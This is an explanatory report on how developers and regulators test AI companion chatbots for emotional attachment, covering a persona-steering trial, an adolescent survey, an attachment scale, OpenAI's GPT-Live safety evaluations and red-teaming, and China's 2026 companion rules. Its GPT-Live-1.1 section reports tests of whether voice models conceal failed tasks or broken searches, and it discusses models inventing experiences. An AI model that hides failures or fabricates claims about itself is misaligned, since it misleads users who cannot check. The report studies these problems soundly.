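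These narrow intervals make the result more informative than the null result of the OpenAI and MIT trial. On average, the choice between a warm and a cold persona probably has very little effect on emotional health within a month. The result is less informative about a small group of vulnerable users, whose decline could go undetected in an average.

It also compares one chatbot with another rather than with no chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that does make that comparison. In it, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but with about 90 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more.

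In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed their emotions for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who discussed policy. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, so the researchers suspect that they missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

Whether any of this resembles addiction is debatable. Gausen, who also works at the UK AI Security Institute, presented the results in a talk whose published summary refers to "addiction-like patterns" (Gausen, 2025, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*). The paper is more cautious. With drugs, a larger dose usually strengthens dependence, whereas the strongest persona put people off. Kirk and colleagues think "displacement" may be a better term, meaning the chatbot takes up time people could spend on something healthier. That is also unproven,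 because the warm versions didn't measurably reduce social health compared with the cold ones.

### Two written dialogues for adolescents

Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults. In *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15 read two short dialogues in random order. In both, a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages the student to raise this with the group.

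The relational chatbot talks like a friend. It tells the student, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The transparent chatbot is kind but more informational, and reminds the student that AI doesn't experience feelings. GPT-4.5 wrote both dialogues, which are 175 and 179 words long.

| Preferred style | Adolescents | Parents, for their child |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
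| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who weren't sure or wanted neither chatbot. Twenty-seven adolescents wanted neither, compared with about 35 who preferred the transparent one.

Adolescents rated the relational chatbot as more human-like, likeable and trustworthy, and felt emotionally closer to it. Its average helpfulness score was also 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale, a larger gap than the 0.31 for trust, though the helpfulness difference wasn't statistically significant in Kim and colleagues' model. They conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful, which would mean a developer could make a chatbot more transparent without making it less useful. However, a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that the styles were equally helpful.

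The adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent style or liked both. Parents also reported that these adolescents had poorer friendships than those who liked both. The adolescents themselves reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style.

Teenagers who preferred the warm, relational chatbot style had close to average anxiety, scoring 51.3 on a scale where the average for young people is 50. The small group who preferred the transparent style scored 44.9, so the gap seems to come mostly from that group's low anxiety. The survey can't show whether poor relationships make the relational style more appealing or whether something else explains both.

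Written dialogues are good for comparing first impressions. Every participant sees the same words, and nobody has to confide in an untested model. This survey took about 15 minutes, so a developer can collect hundreds of judgments in a few days. But the adolescents were reading about someone else's problem, and a preference for one chatbot doesn't show that they would return to it every night. In the adult trial, more than half of the warm versions' initial advantage in engagement had disappeared by the twentieth session, and a single reading can't detect a decline like that.

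There was only one dialogue in each style, so the result may also depend on details of the writing. For instance, the student calls the day "awful" in one dialogue but says only that it was not good in the other.

### Why minors rarely take part before launch

A developer would need permission from parents and agreement from the children to run a month-long trial with 13-year-olds. Kim and colleagues obtained both for a short survey by sending each parent a link to pass on to their child, but they acknowledge that online recruitment leaves some doubt about who is answering. That doubt matters more in a trial of an unreleased model, because researchers have to know that a participant is 13 and be able to reach a parent quickly if something goes wrong.

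Requiring parental permission can also bias the sample. A teenager who talks to a chatbot because home is difficult may not want a parent to know, and a parent who is barely involved may never answer the invitation. Researchers would then miss some of the adolescents most likely to become attached.

Developers therefore rely on substitutes. They can show adolescents written dialogues, ask parents and child psychologists to judge replies, simulate young users, or test a voice model with child-like voices, as OpenAI did for GPT-Live. These methods can reveal replies that no teenager should receive, but they cannot measure whether a teenager becomes attached over several weeks. Trials with adults aged 18 to 20 come closer, but developers would still have to guess how much stronger or weaker the effect is at 13.

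### A scale built from users' own accounts

Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at parting with one question a week. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) offers a longer questionnaire, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI). Older scales often adapt questions about bonds between people. The Experiences in Human–AI Relationships Scale, for example, measures anxiety about the bond and avoidance of closeness, two dimensions taken from research on adult attachment.

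Chen and colleagues started by interviewing 52 Chinese adults who had an emotional relationship with an AI, 35 of whom described the AI as a romantic partner. The researchers turned recurring themes into 51 statements and cut two after three experts reviewed them. Then 673 chatbot users rated how much they agreed with the remaining 49, from 1 to 5.

The researchers grouped the statements using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds questions people tend to answer in similar ways. They analyzed answers only from the 474 participants who saw their AI as more than a tool or assistant. They used half of these answers to build the final scale, which has 20 statements in four groups. The grouping held reasonably well in the other half.

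| Part of the scale | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotional realism | "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me." |
| Separation anxiety | Being heartbroken if an update meant that the AI no longer recognised the user |
| Emotional investment | "I often proactively share my daily life with the AI." |
| Romantic intimacy | "I enjoy having intimate interactions with the AI." |

People who saw their AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23 on the scale, those who saw it as a confidant 3.59, and those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative 4.17. The scale could pass this test fairly easily, because people who call an AI their partner will naturally agree with statements about romance. It is more useful to know that scores correlated more strongly with the share of a person's conversations that were emotional (0.44) than with daily time spent (0.27), so the scale measures more than heavy use.

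HAABI's main addition to the older attachment scale is to separate kinds of bond. Two users could have the same total even if one fears losing a friend and the other enjoys a romance. Emotional realism also has no close equivalent in a scale designed for human partners, since people seldom wonder whether a friend is conscious. HAABI doesn't assume that a bond is harmful, so a high score indicates attachment rather than emotional reliance.

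The scale has weaknesses as a pre-release test. Chen and colleagues removed every reverse-worded statement, so someone who agrees with everything will seem strongly bonded. The participants were Chinese and mostly in their early twenties. Each answered only once, so nobody knows how well the scale detects change over a month. People who use an AI purely as a tool may score near the bottom, which would make early changes hard to see.

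### Choosing a persona before launch

A developer can access its own model's activations, so it could train a steering vector and test several strengths before choosing a default persona. It would need to include the persona it already sells and measure both liking and attachment over several weeks. For a voice product, participants would have to speak to the model, because Kirk and colleagues' results come from text.

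Invented results for four strengths show how the decision might work:

| Strength | Engaging, first session | Engaging, last session | Sadness at parting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 56 | 60 | 34 |
| 0 | 62 | 62 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 64 | 46 |
| 1 | 64 | 59 | 42 |

A one-day preference test would strongly favour the persona at 0.5. After a month, that persona is only two points more engaging than the one at 0, and it leaves people eight points sadder at parting. If the developer had decided in advance to choose the persona with the least sadness among those within three points of the most engaging, it would release the model at 0. The developer has to judge how wide to make that margin, because a trial cannot determine how much attachment is acceptable for a given gain in enjoyment.

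The cost is modest for a large company. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses. If each of 21 sessions took 15 minutes including the questions, a participant would earn £63, and 2,000 participants would cost about £126,000 before bonuses, recruitment fees and staff. Their three studies, including a small one to calibrate the vector, took just under twelve weeks in total, less time than the expert testing of GPT-4o in 2024.

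A trial of that size is better at comparing warm with cold than at choosing between neighbouring strengths. With about 360 people completing the trial at each strength, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting half that difference across five strengths would require about 7,850 people to complete the trial, and paying them would cost around £500,000.

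### Making people attached in order to measure it

The ethical objection to these trials is that researchers deliberately encourage people to become attached to a chatbot, then switch it off and ask how sad they are. Some participants will be lonelier than the researchers realise. Consent is also incomplete, because participants might respond differently if they were told exactly what the chatbot was designed to do.

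Kirk and colleagues had approval from two ethics bodies and obtained informed consent. Participants had a button to stop a conversation and report harm, which they used only for technical problems. Afterwards, the researchers explained the study's aims and provided material on relationships with AI. More than 93% of participants said they had enjoyed taking part. This is weak reassurance, because the study's central claim is that people can like an AI less while wanting it more, so enjoyment and attachment may be largely unrelated.

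Explaining a manipulation afterwards doesn't always undo its effects. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month to a companion chatbot called Day, which had hidden goals for each conversation. When the researchers revealed the goals, some participants felt empowered, while others felt disenchanted and manipulated.

The best argument for the trials is that developers already release warm personas to millions of people who haven't agreed to an experiment and whom nobody is monitoring. A trial exposes a few hundred people to each persona for minutes a day, with a way to stop. This argument works well for personas close to those already on sale, but less well for a persona at a strength of 0.5, which was warmer than the typical model of 2025.

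The harm in the trial was probably small on average, given the wellbeing scores, but not necessarily zero. About 800 people received a relationship-seeking version. The researchers estimated that one in 23 of them showed the dependency pattern when they otherwise would not have, which implies about 35 people. The paper reports no later check on whether the month-long users still missed the chatbot after the shutdown.

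A developer could reduce the risk by testing only its current persona and cooler ones, so that nobody receives a warmer model than they could already use. It could also let participants taper off and contact them again a month later. Excluding people with a history of depression or severe loneliness would protect them during the trial, but they would first encounter the persona at launch, when the developer would know least about how it affects them.

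## GPT-Live, 2026: tests built for spoken conversation

When OpenAI launched GPT-Live on July 8, 2026, more than 150 million people a week were already using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published that day, reports how the model replied to difficult spoken prompts, including prompts from people who may be relying on it emotionally. The safety results don't include a month-long user trial like the one Kirk and colleagues ran. The card covers GPT-Live-1, for paying users, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, for everyone else, and compares each with the version of Advanced Voice Mode that it replaced.

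### Real recordings and invented prompts

In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o's speech mostly by having a synthetic voice read out old written prompts. For GPT-Live, it built two new test sets.

The first test uses audio from users who had agreed to share their voice chats. OpenAI removed personal details and, in each category, built the test set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not yet handled ideally. It then transcribed the audio, generated a reply from the model under test and graded that reply for safety.

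The second set is synthetic. OpenAI generated text prompts from its safety policies, aiming at difficult cases and the boundaries of what the policies allow, then converted them to speech and played them to the model. This method covers situations that rarely occur in recordings.

Synthetic prompts and real recordings can sound quite different. A synthetic prompt on emotional reliance might be "You're all I need now, so promise you'll never leave me." In a real recording, a man might complain about his commute for twenty minutes and then say that the model is better company than anyone at work.

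The table shows the change from Advanced Voice Mode to GPT-Live in four of the categories. Higher is better. The card doesn't define the score, but it is presumably the share of replies that pass, like OpenAI's score for its text models.

| Category | Real audio, full model | Real audio, mini | Synthetic, full model | Synthetic, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
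| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |

Both new models did much better than the old ones on self-harm and illicit behaviour, in both sets. They improved on emotional reliance only with synthetic prompts. With real audio, the full model's failure rate rose from 12% to 18%, and the mini still failed 22% of the time. Emotional reliance was each new model's worst category on real audio. Because OpenAI chose difficult prompts, these rates don't show how often users receive a bad reply.

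### How much of the speech the tests covered

OpenAI writes that it transcribed the real recordings and then generated the replies, so GPT-Live may have received only the transcripts. If so, the test left out the user's tone of voice, as the 2024 method did. In the synthetic set, the model did receive audio, but the speech was machine-generated. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the graders listened to GPT-Live's replies or read them. If they read them, a reply with harmless words and a wounded tone might have passed.

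Both tests also treat a conversation as a prompt followed by a response, although GPT-Live has no fixed turns. The card reports no safety test of the sounds the model makes while someone else is talking. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) does report a gain of 30 percentage points over an earlier voice model on Full Duplex Bench, a test of pauses, interruptions and listening sounds. That test can show whether an "mhmm" comes at the right moment, but not whether it encourages someone to do something harmful.

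### Why the two sets disagree

OpenAI says the synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed risks, while the real recordings often have longer histories, ambiguous context and users who keep trying to steer the model. A good score on the synthetic set suggests that the model learned from its safety training, but the model may not perform as well in real conversations. OpenAI adds that failures on real audio can be subtler and less severe, though still important.

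Ambiguity and long histories could reasonably explain why GPT-Live-1 did worse on real conversations, but Advanced Voice Mode did better on them, scoring 0.88 on real audio and only 0.72 on synthetic prompts. If those features simply made a test harder, the older model should also have scored lower on the recordings. OpenAI's explanation therefore leaves out whatever changed between the two models.

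GPT-Live may have learned the textbook cases. OpenAI wrote the synthetic prompts from its policies, and if it also used those policies to produce training examples, the test would resemble the training. The model would then recognise "promise you'll never leave me" but miss the remark about better company. The mental health scores fit this explanation. The full model improved from 0.57 to 0.84 on synthetic prompts but didn't improve on real audio.

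Delegation may also have contributed. GPT-Live hands harder tasks to another model, which at launch was GPT-5.5, and OpenAI ran the tests with delegation on. A question about making a drug might go to GPT-5.5, which has its own safety training. A chat about loneliness needs no web search or long reasoning, so the voice model probably answers it alone. Part of the large improvement on illicit behaviour could therefore come from GPT-5.5. The card doesn't report how often the models delegated, but OpenAI could measure the effect of delegation by repeating the tests with it off.

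A third possibility is that the more natural model is slightly more likely to encourage attachment, as the more conversational GPT-5.1 Instant may have been. The fall could also be due to chance.

OpenAI could separate some of these explanations by running the same 200 real conversations in three forms: the original recording, a synthetic voice reading the same words, and only the user's last message. If GPT-Live did worse with the original recording than with the synthetic voice, the human voice would be part of the problem. If it did much better with only the last message, the earlier turns would be the problem. Those turns include Advanced Voice Mode's replies, whose style GPT-Live may have copied.

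OpenAI doesn't break the failures down by severity, so readers can't check that the ones on real audio were mild. Mild failures would also be less reassuring here than in tests for weapon instructions, because slightly clingy replies may do harm mainly by being repeated.

### Testing the claim of "not statistically significant"

OpenAI calls the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 a "slight regression" and notes that it isn't statistically significant. A gap this large could fairly easily arise by chance between two equally good models, but these two may still differ. How informative the result is depends on the number of prompts, which OpenAI doesn't give in the card.

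If each model answers a separate random set of prompts, the size needed follows from a standard formula:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of prompts per model, p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For pass rates of 0.88 and 0.82, n is about 550. A test with fewer prompts would often fail to detect a real fall of this size.

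| Prompts per model | Chance of detecting a real fall from 0.88 to 0.82 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 22% |
| 200 | 39% |
| 550 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

OpenAI probably gave both models the same prompts, which makes a comparison more sensitive because the difficulty of each prompt affects both models. If 10% of the prompts went from pass to fail and 4% went from fail to pass, a net fall of six points, about 300 prompts would give the same 80% chance of detecting that fall.

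OpenAI described the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 on the real-audio set for emotional reliance as not significant. If it treated the samples as independent, a gap of that size would have become significant at around 270 prompts per model, or at most about 390 allowing for rounding, so the set was probably smaller than that. With 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 13 points to a gain of one point, so the lack of significance would not show that the score was unchanged.

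A set of this size can easily confirm a big improvement, such as the rise from 0.74 to 0.97 on illicit behaviour, which would be statistically significant with a few dozen prompts. But it can miss a moderate decline, so relying on statistical significance will tend to confirm a card's reported improvements more readily than its declines.

A developer can avoid this with a non-inferiority test, in which it decides beforehand how large a decline it would accept and then has to show that the real decline is smaller. If OpenAI had set the limit at three points, and both models really passed 88% of the time, it would have needed about 1,450 prompts per model for an 80% chance of showing that the decline was within the limit, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a model that was three points worse. It would have needed fewer if both models answered the same prompts. That is a lot of real audio to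 collect and check, but an automated grader could score it fairly cheaply.

### An advantage for the new model

OpenAI built the real-audio set around Advanced Voice Mode's shortcomings. A test made from an old model's failures tends to favour the new model, as with the first emotional reliance test for text, so the fall is harder to dismiss.

The advantage may have been small for emotional reliance. Advanced Voice Mode still scored 0.88 on these prompts, perhaps because a reply can be less than ideal without being unsafe. It may also have done better on some prompts the second time. Any advantage would have helped GPT-Live-1, which still scored lower.

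The same effect could have exaggerated the gains elsewhere. OpenAI also focused its synthetic prompts on areas where it expected its existing models to do badly, so some of the rise from 0.72 to 0.91 may reflect the choice of prompts. A fairer set would include cases that GPT-Live handled badly in early testing, or a random sample of emotional conversations from both models.

### Three rounds of red-teaming

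Red-teamers from inside and outside OpenAI tested GPT-Live in several languages. They began with a very early version that had no safety training, then completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved the safeguards. In each round they tested the model without the separate programs that monitor conversations in ChatGPT. The first round gave OpenAI a baseline, which helps distinguish behaviour that safety training fixed from behaviour that was never a problem.

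The testers covered self-harm, emotional reliance, scams and manipulation, as well as risks particular to speech. They tried child-like voices, presumably to see how the model treats someone who sounds like a child, and checked whether it would imitate a person, identify a speaker or infer sensitive traits. They also deliberately disturbed the audio, which was an improvement on 2024, when OpenAI had only anecdotal evidence that noise and interruptions weakened GPT-4o's safeguards. The card includes no result for this test.

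Early testing found that GPT-Live complied with the policy on voice imitation by default, whereas GPT-4o had required a special classifier. OpenAI therefore shifted its focus to sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI reports that later rounds of testing confirmed that its fixes were robust.

That conclusion seems to conflict with the lower score on real audio, but both could be correct. The model may no longer declare its love when red-teamers try to make it do so, yet still fail in ordinary conversations in ways that nobody thought to test. The card doesn't give the number of testers, their professions or the length of their conversations, so "robust" is difficult to assess. OpenAI published more of this information for GPT-4o.

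Emotional reliance still had no formal role in OpenAI's procedure for severe risks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the launch for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. After the sycophancy episode of April 2025, OpenAI had promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, but the card doesn't set a score for emotional reliance that would have blocked this one.

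### Safeguards that act during a call

Users hear a spoken reply as the model produces it, so a voice service has to act while the model is speaking, whereas a text service can check the finished reply before showing it. OpenAI checks both sides of a GPT-Live conversation as it happens. When the system detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer the model towards a safer reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or display support resources as text. In higher-risk cases it can end the call.

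OpenAI also adapted ChatGPT's crisis support, including helpline referrals, for speech. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can switch voice off, and OpenAI may notify them of signs of possible self-harm.

OpenAI doesn't report how well the live checks work. For GPT-4o's voice classifier, it published both the share of violations caught and the share of alarms that were correct. False alarms matter more when a system makes many checks in one call. Suppose it checks a ten-minute call every three seconds, or 200 times, and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. If these errors are independent, about 18% of harmless calls will set off at least one alarm.

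Live checks suit sudden dangers better than slow ones. If a caller mentions taking an overdose, the system can react within seconds. But a student who has a harmless conversation with it every night may never set off an alarm, even if she has stopped going out. To notice this change, OpenAI would have to compare her calls over several weeks. Ending a call is also a blunt response to attachment, because someone who has just said that nobody else listens may feel rejected. Neither the card nor the launch post specifies which safeguard, if any, applies to emotional reliance.

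### Preference after five to ten minutes

OpenAI also had people compare GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations lasting five to ten minutes. They said which model they preferred overall and judged how natural the conversation felt and how well each model handled turns and interruptions. They chose GPT-Live-1 over Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time, and chose the mini over Advanced Voice Mode 69.2% of the time.

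Much of this preference probably comes from being interrupted less rather than from attachment. Advanced Voice Mode often spoke when the user had only paused to think, and people are right to find that irritating. OpenAI reports that Speak, a language-learning company, cut interruptions by almost 80% in early evaluations of GPT-Live-1 compared with older turn-based systems, which gave learners more time to find their words.

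A preference test can't separate this benefit from the appeal of a voice that says "yeah" while someone describes a bad day. OpenAI could separate them by giving one group the full GPT-Live and another a version that waits patiently but makes no listening sounds. If people liked both equally, OpenAI could reduce the sounds without losing users.

Ten minutes is also too short to show how a preference develops. OpenAI could have repeated the sessions over several weeks during its preview, as Kirk and colleagues did in their trial. In *8th July 2026*, Willison (2026) wrote on launch day that he had been using the new voice model in the iPhone app for "a few weeks". Others with early access could have answered the same short attachment questionnaire each week, alongside a group that kept Advanced Voice Mode. Neither the card nor the launch post includes results from such a preview.

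### The promised monitoring

At launch, OpenAI said it would measure and monitor emotional reliance over the longer term, building on its earlier research into emotional use of ChatGPT. This could answer questions that pre-launch tests could not, particularly whether people who moved from the old voice to the new one became more dependent on it.

As of late November 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any results from this monitoring. The recent documents listed on its safety site include a card for the next voice model but no monitoring report. That list is partial, and results could also come out as a research paper. The MIT collaboration took several months to go from the first survey to publication, so four months without results isn't strong evidence that OpenAI dropped the plan.

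OpenAI has sometimes published early data from live use much sooner; the launch card for GPT-5.1 Instant included a first estimate. The GPT-Live card has no such estimate, so readers can't tell whether the lower score on real audio reflects how the model behaves in daily use.

If OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment also held among the 150 million people who use voice and dictation, that would be 225,000 people, which should be plenty of cases to study. OpenAI could also repeat its November 2024 survey of voice users to see whether the answers had shifted, but the mix of users has changed since then. Releasing GPT-Live to a random subset of users a month early would have allowed a much better comparison.

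### GPT-Live-1.1

OpenAI replaced both models in October 2026 with GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version called GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, which have better sound and pronunciation. The Belarusian technology site kv.by reports in *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1* that OpenAI found the new models generally matched their predecessors on safety but did worse on emotional reliance, mental health, violence and sensitive content (most likely sexual content). OpenAI plans to investigate the causes and improve the results in later releases.

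The article gives no scores, so the size and statistical significance of the declines are unknown. The decline on emotional reliance is still notable because the full model had already scored lower than Advanced Voice Mode on real audio in July. Suppose a third model scored 0.76 on the same kind of test, with 200 prompts per model. Neither the drop from 0.88 to 0.82 nor the one from 0.82 to 0.76 would be statistically significant, but the total drop from 0.88 to 0.76 would be. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one could miss the overall decline, so it should also keep an older model in the comparison.

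OpenAI also tested whether GPT-Live-1.1 would hide its failures. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's card for two text models from the same month, has a section on "avoiding deceptive interactions with users". Its subsections cover "blocker deception", where an obstacle presumably prevents the model from finishing a task, and a broken search tool. An honest response would state that the model couldn't finish the task or search.

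The voice models had mixed results on what seem to be similar tests, kv.by reports. In programming tasks, the full GPT-Live-1.1 admitted problems more often than its predecessor, while Quip did so slightly less often. When the models had no internet access, Quip did better than its predecessor and the full model did worse. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards in the public product.

This kind of honesty matters in speech because a listener has little to check. If GPT-Live says "I've just looked, and the pharmacy is open until nine," the user may have no reason to suspect that the search failed. People who trust the voice may be the least likely to check the hours themselves.

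The tests that kv.by describes concern tasks, but a voice model can also mislead people about itself. A claim such as "I was thinking about you earlier" is false, and no search tool could correct it. In a test for this, simulated users would ask the model what it did all day, whether it missed them and whether it minds when they hang up. The grader would count invented experiences as deception even when the user seemed to enjoy them.

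### Custom voices and other companies' personas

In ChatGPT, GPT-Live uses only preset voices, and OpenAI writes the instructions that shape its character. Since September 10, 2026, other companies have been able to build GPT-Live-1 into their own products through OpenAI's API. OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1.1 to developers through the API on November 19, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務*, 2026).

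These companies can change most of what might make a voice appealing. OpenAI lets them set its tone, pace and conversational style through the system prompt, and offers a wider choice of voices than before. Eligible companies can also ask OpenAI's sales staff for a custom voice. Companies can replace the model that does the reasoning with one from another developer, which may have had quite different safety training.

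The July scores apply to GPT-Live as OpenAI set it up for ChatGPT, so they don't show how the model behaves when an app gives it a soft, breathy voice and instructs it to sound overjoyed at every call. OpenAI's post on the API release doesn't report any safety tests of such combinations or mention whether the safeguards that interrupt or end calls in ChatGPT also run in other companies' products. The post's examples are restaurant bookings, language lessons and medical appointments, where attachment is a small concern, but it would be a much greater concern in a companion app.

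OpenAI can't test every combination, since 20 voices, ten styles and five reasoning models would already make 1,000. But it could test the extremes by running its emotional reliance prompts with the warmest voice and an affectionate system prompt, then publishing how far the score falls. It could also require companies that request a custom voice to submit their system prompt and run the same test before launch.

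The price may limit heavy use in some products. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for the voice layer, so a user who talks for an hour every night costs the company running the app about $90 a month, excluding the reasoning model. With a flat $20 subscription, the company would lose money on that user and have a reason to encourage shorter calls. But if it charged by the minute, it would earn more from longer calls and have good reason to choose the voice that users found hardest to stop talking to.

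## China's rules of July 2026 and other legal duties to test

OpenAI decided for itself which tests of emotional reliance to run on GPT-Live, what score was good enough and how much to publish. In China, a company that offers a companion chatbot to the public has had to assess the safety of its service and report the results to a regulator since July 15, 2026. Most American laws on chatbots apply only once people are using the product.

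### Which services the measures cover

Five Chinese government departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on April 10, 2026. The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 has published a full translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and offer continuing emotional interaction through text, images, audio or video. Tools for customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and research are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

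That condition can be hard to apply. Suppose a student uses a study assistant for algebra, and after a few weeks also talks to it every night about her parents' divorce. The company still sells a study tool, but she is using it as a companion. The legal commentator 张 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼*, asks whether regulators can sensibly draw the line by type of service when general chatbots such as ChatGPT can also cause dependence. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, concludes that the distinction between "AI companions" and chatbots that people use for company isn't meaningful for policy.

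The measures probably don't apply to companies that serve Chinese users from abroad, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

### What a provider must assess, and when

A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to its provincial internet regulator in any of these situations:

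- It launches a human-like interaction service or adds such a feature.
- New technology causes a major change in the service.
- The service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- There is a safety risk that could affect national security or the public interest.
- The regulator requires an assessment.

Latham & Watkins read the launch rule as requiring an assessment before launch, although the Japanese translation says only "when" a provider launches. The difference matters little for apps, because app stores must check the assessment and can refuse to list an app that breaks the rules. It could matter more for a website or a talking toy, which might not go through an app store.

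The rule on major changes may not cover changes to a model's personality. A provider could argue that an update like the one that made GPT-4o overly flattering in April 2025 involved no new technology and so needed no assessment.

The assessment must cover seven subjects: safeguards, training data, the handling of users in extreme distress, the service's users and how long they spend on it, protections for minors and elderly people, complaints, and the correction of known serious risks. Emotional dependence is not on the list, though a provider might discuss it under safeguards. The rules don't require a conversation with a simulated user, a questionnaire or a trial, and they set no passing score.

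Some of these subjects also make little sense at launch, when nobody has used the service or complained about it. The assessment at 100,000 monthly users could be more informative. If 0.15% of them showed heightened attachment, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, there would be about 150 such people to study, and presumably more on a companion app.

Of the listed subjects, time of use is the closest to dependence, but an average can hide heavy users. If 99,000 users talk for ten minutes a day and 1,000 talk for four hours, the average is 12.3 minutes, only 2.3 minutes more than if everyone talked for ten. A regulator would learn more from the share of users who talk for over two hours a day.

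### Dependence, minors and long conversations

Outside the assessment, the measures prohibit providers from pandering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. In the Japanese translation, these are a single prohibition on pandering that causes dependence and harms relationships. On that reading, the ban is close to OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance, and a regulator would need evidence from outside the transcript to prove a violation.

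Providers also must not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service. They must be able to warn of excessive dependence, and when they notice signs of it in a user, they must prominently remind the user that the content comes from an AI. The measures don't specify how many signs require a reminder, or how reliably providers must detect them.

After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user of the time. Latham & Watkins' summary links this reminder to users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules applies it to everyone. Someone who talks to a companion for 90 minutes every night, or about 45 hours a month, would never receive the reminder.

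The rules for minors are stricter. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or virtual relatives, and need a parent's consent to offer any other human-like interaction service to a child under 14. They must also identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and parental controls. A tester can check the ban on virtual partners fairly easily by posing as a 13-year-old and asking the chatbot to be their boyfriend, but it is harder to check whether the provider recognises real 13-year-olds.

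### Changes from the draft

China's internet regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), published a draft for comment that December. It was stricter on several points that matter for testing.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with exemptions for work and study tools |
| Users' dependence | Provider must assess it | Provider must remind users when it notices signs |
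| Safety assessment | Must cover how the provider carries out most of its duties, including those on dependence | Seven named subjects, without dependence |
| User who states a plan for suicide | A person takes over the conversation | Provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Two hours of use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned |
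| Simulating an elderly user's relatives | Banned | No specific ban |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The changes in the second and third rows weakened the measures most as a duty to test. The draft would have required providers to estimate how dependent their users were and to report how they did so. The final wording leaves more to the provider's discretion, and a provider that looks less carefully will notice fewer signs of dependence. But estimating each user's dependence means analysing private conversations and accepting many false alarms, which was a reason to drop the duty.

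### Who checks

The provider assesses itself. Each year the provincial regulator reviews the reports on paper and verifies the facts. If a provider has skipped an assessment, the regulator can order one and inspect the company on site. The measures don't require an outside tester. They also don't require anyone to publish the reports, so researchers can't compare companies' results.

Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) when a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and reach 200,000 yuan when someone's life or health has been harmed. These sums are small for a large company, and the power to stop its service is a much greater threat.

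Technical standards may fill some of the gaps. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, expected national standards to set thresholds that the draft left open. When the measures took effect, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said the supporting standards still had to be developed (郭, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*). He also encouraged providers to test their services on a government-backed "sandbox" platform, which the measures promote but don't require.

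### Features that companies withdrew

Several of the largest providers removed features shortly before the rules took effect. Tencent dropped custom characters from its Yuanbao assistant in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen announced it would disable human-like and user-created agents on July 10, and that ByteDance's Doubao planned to disable its own on July 15. Doubao has more than 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*.

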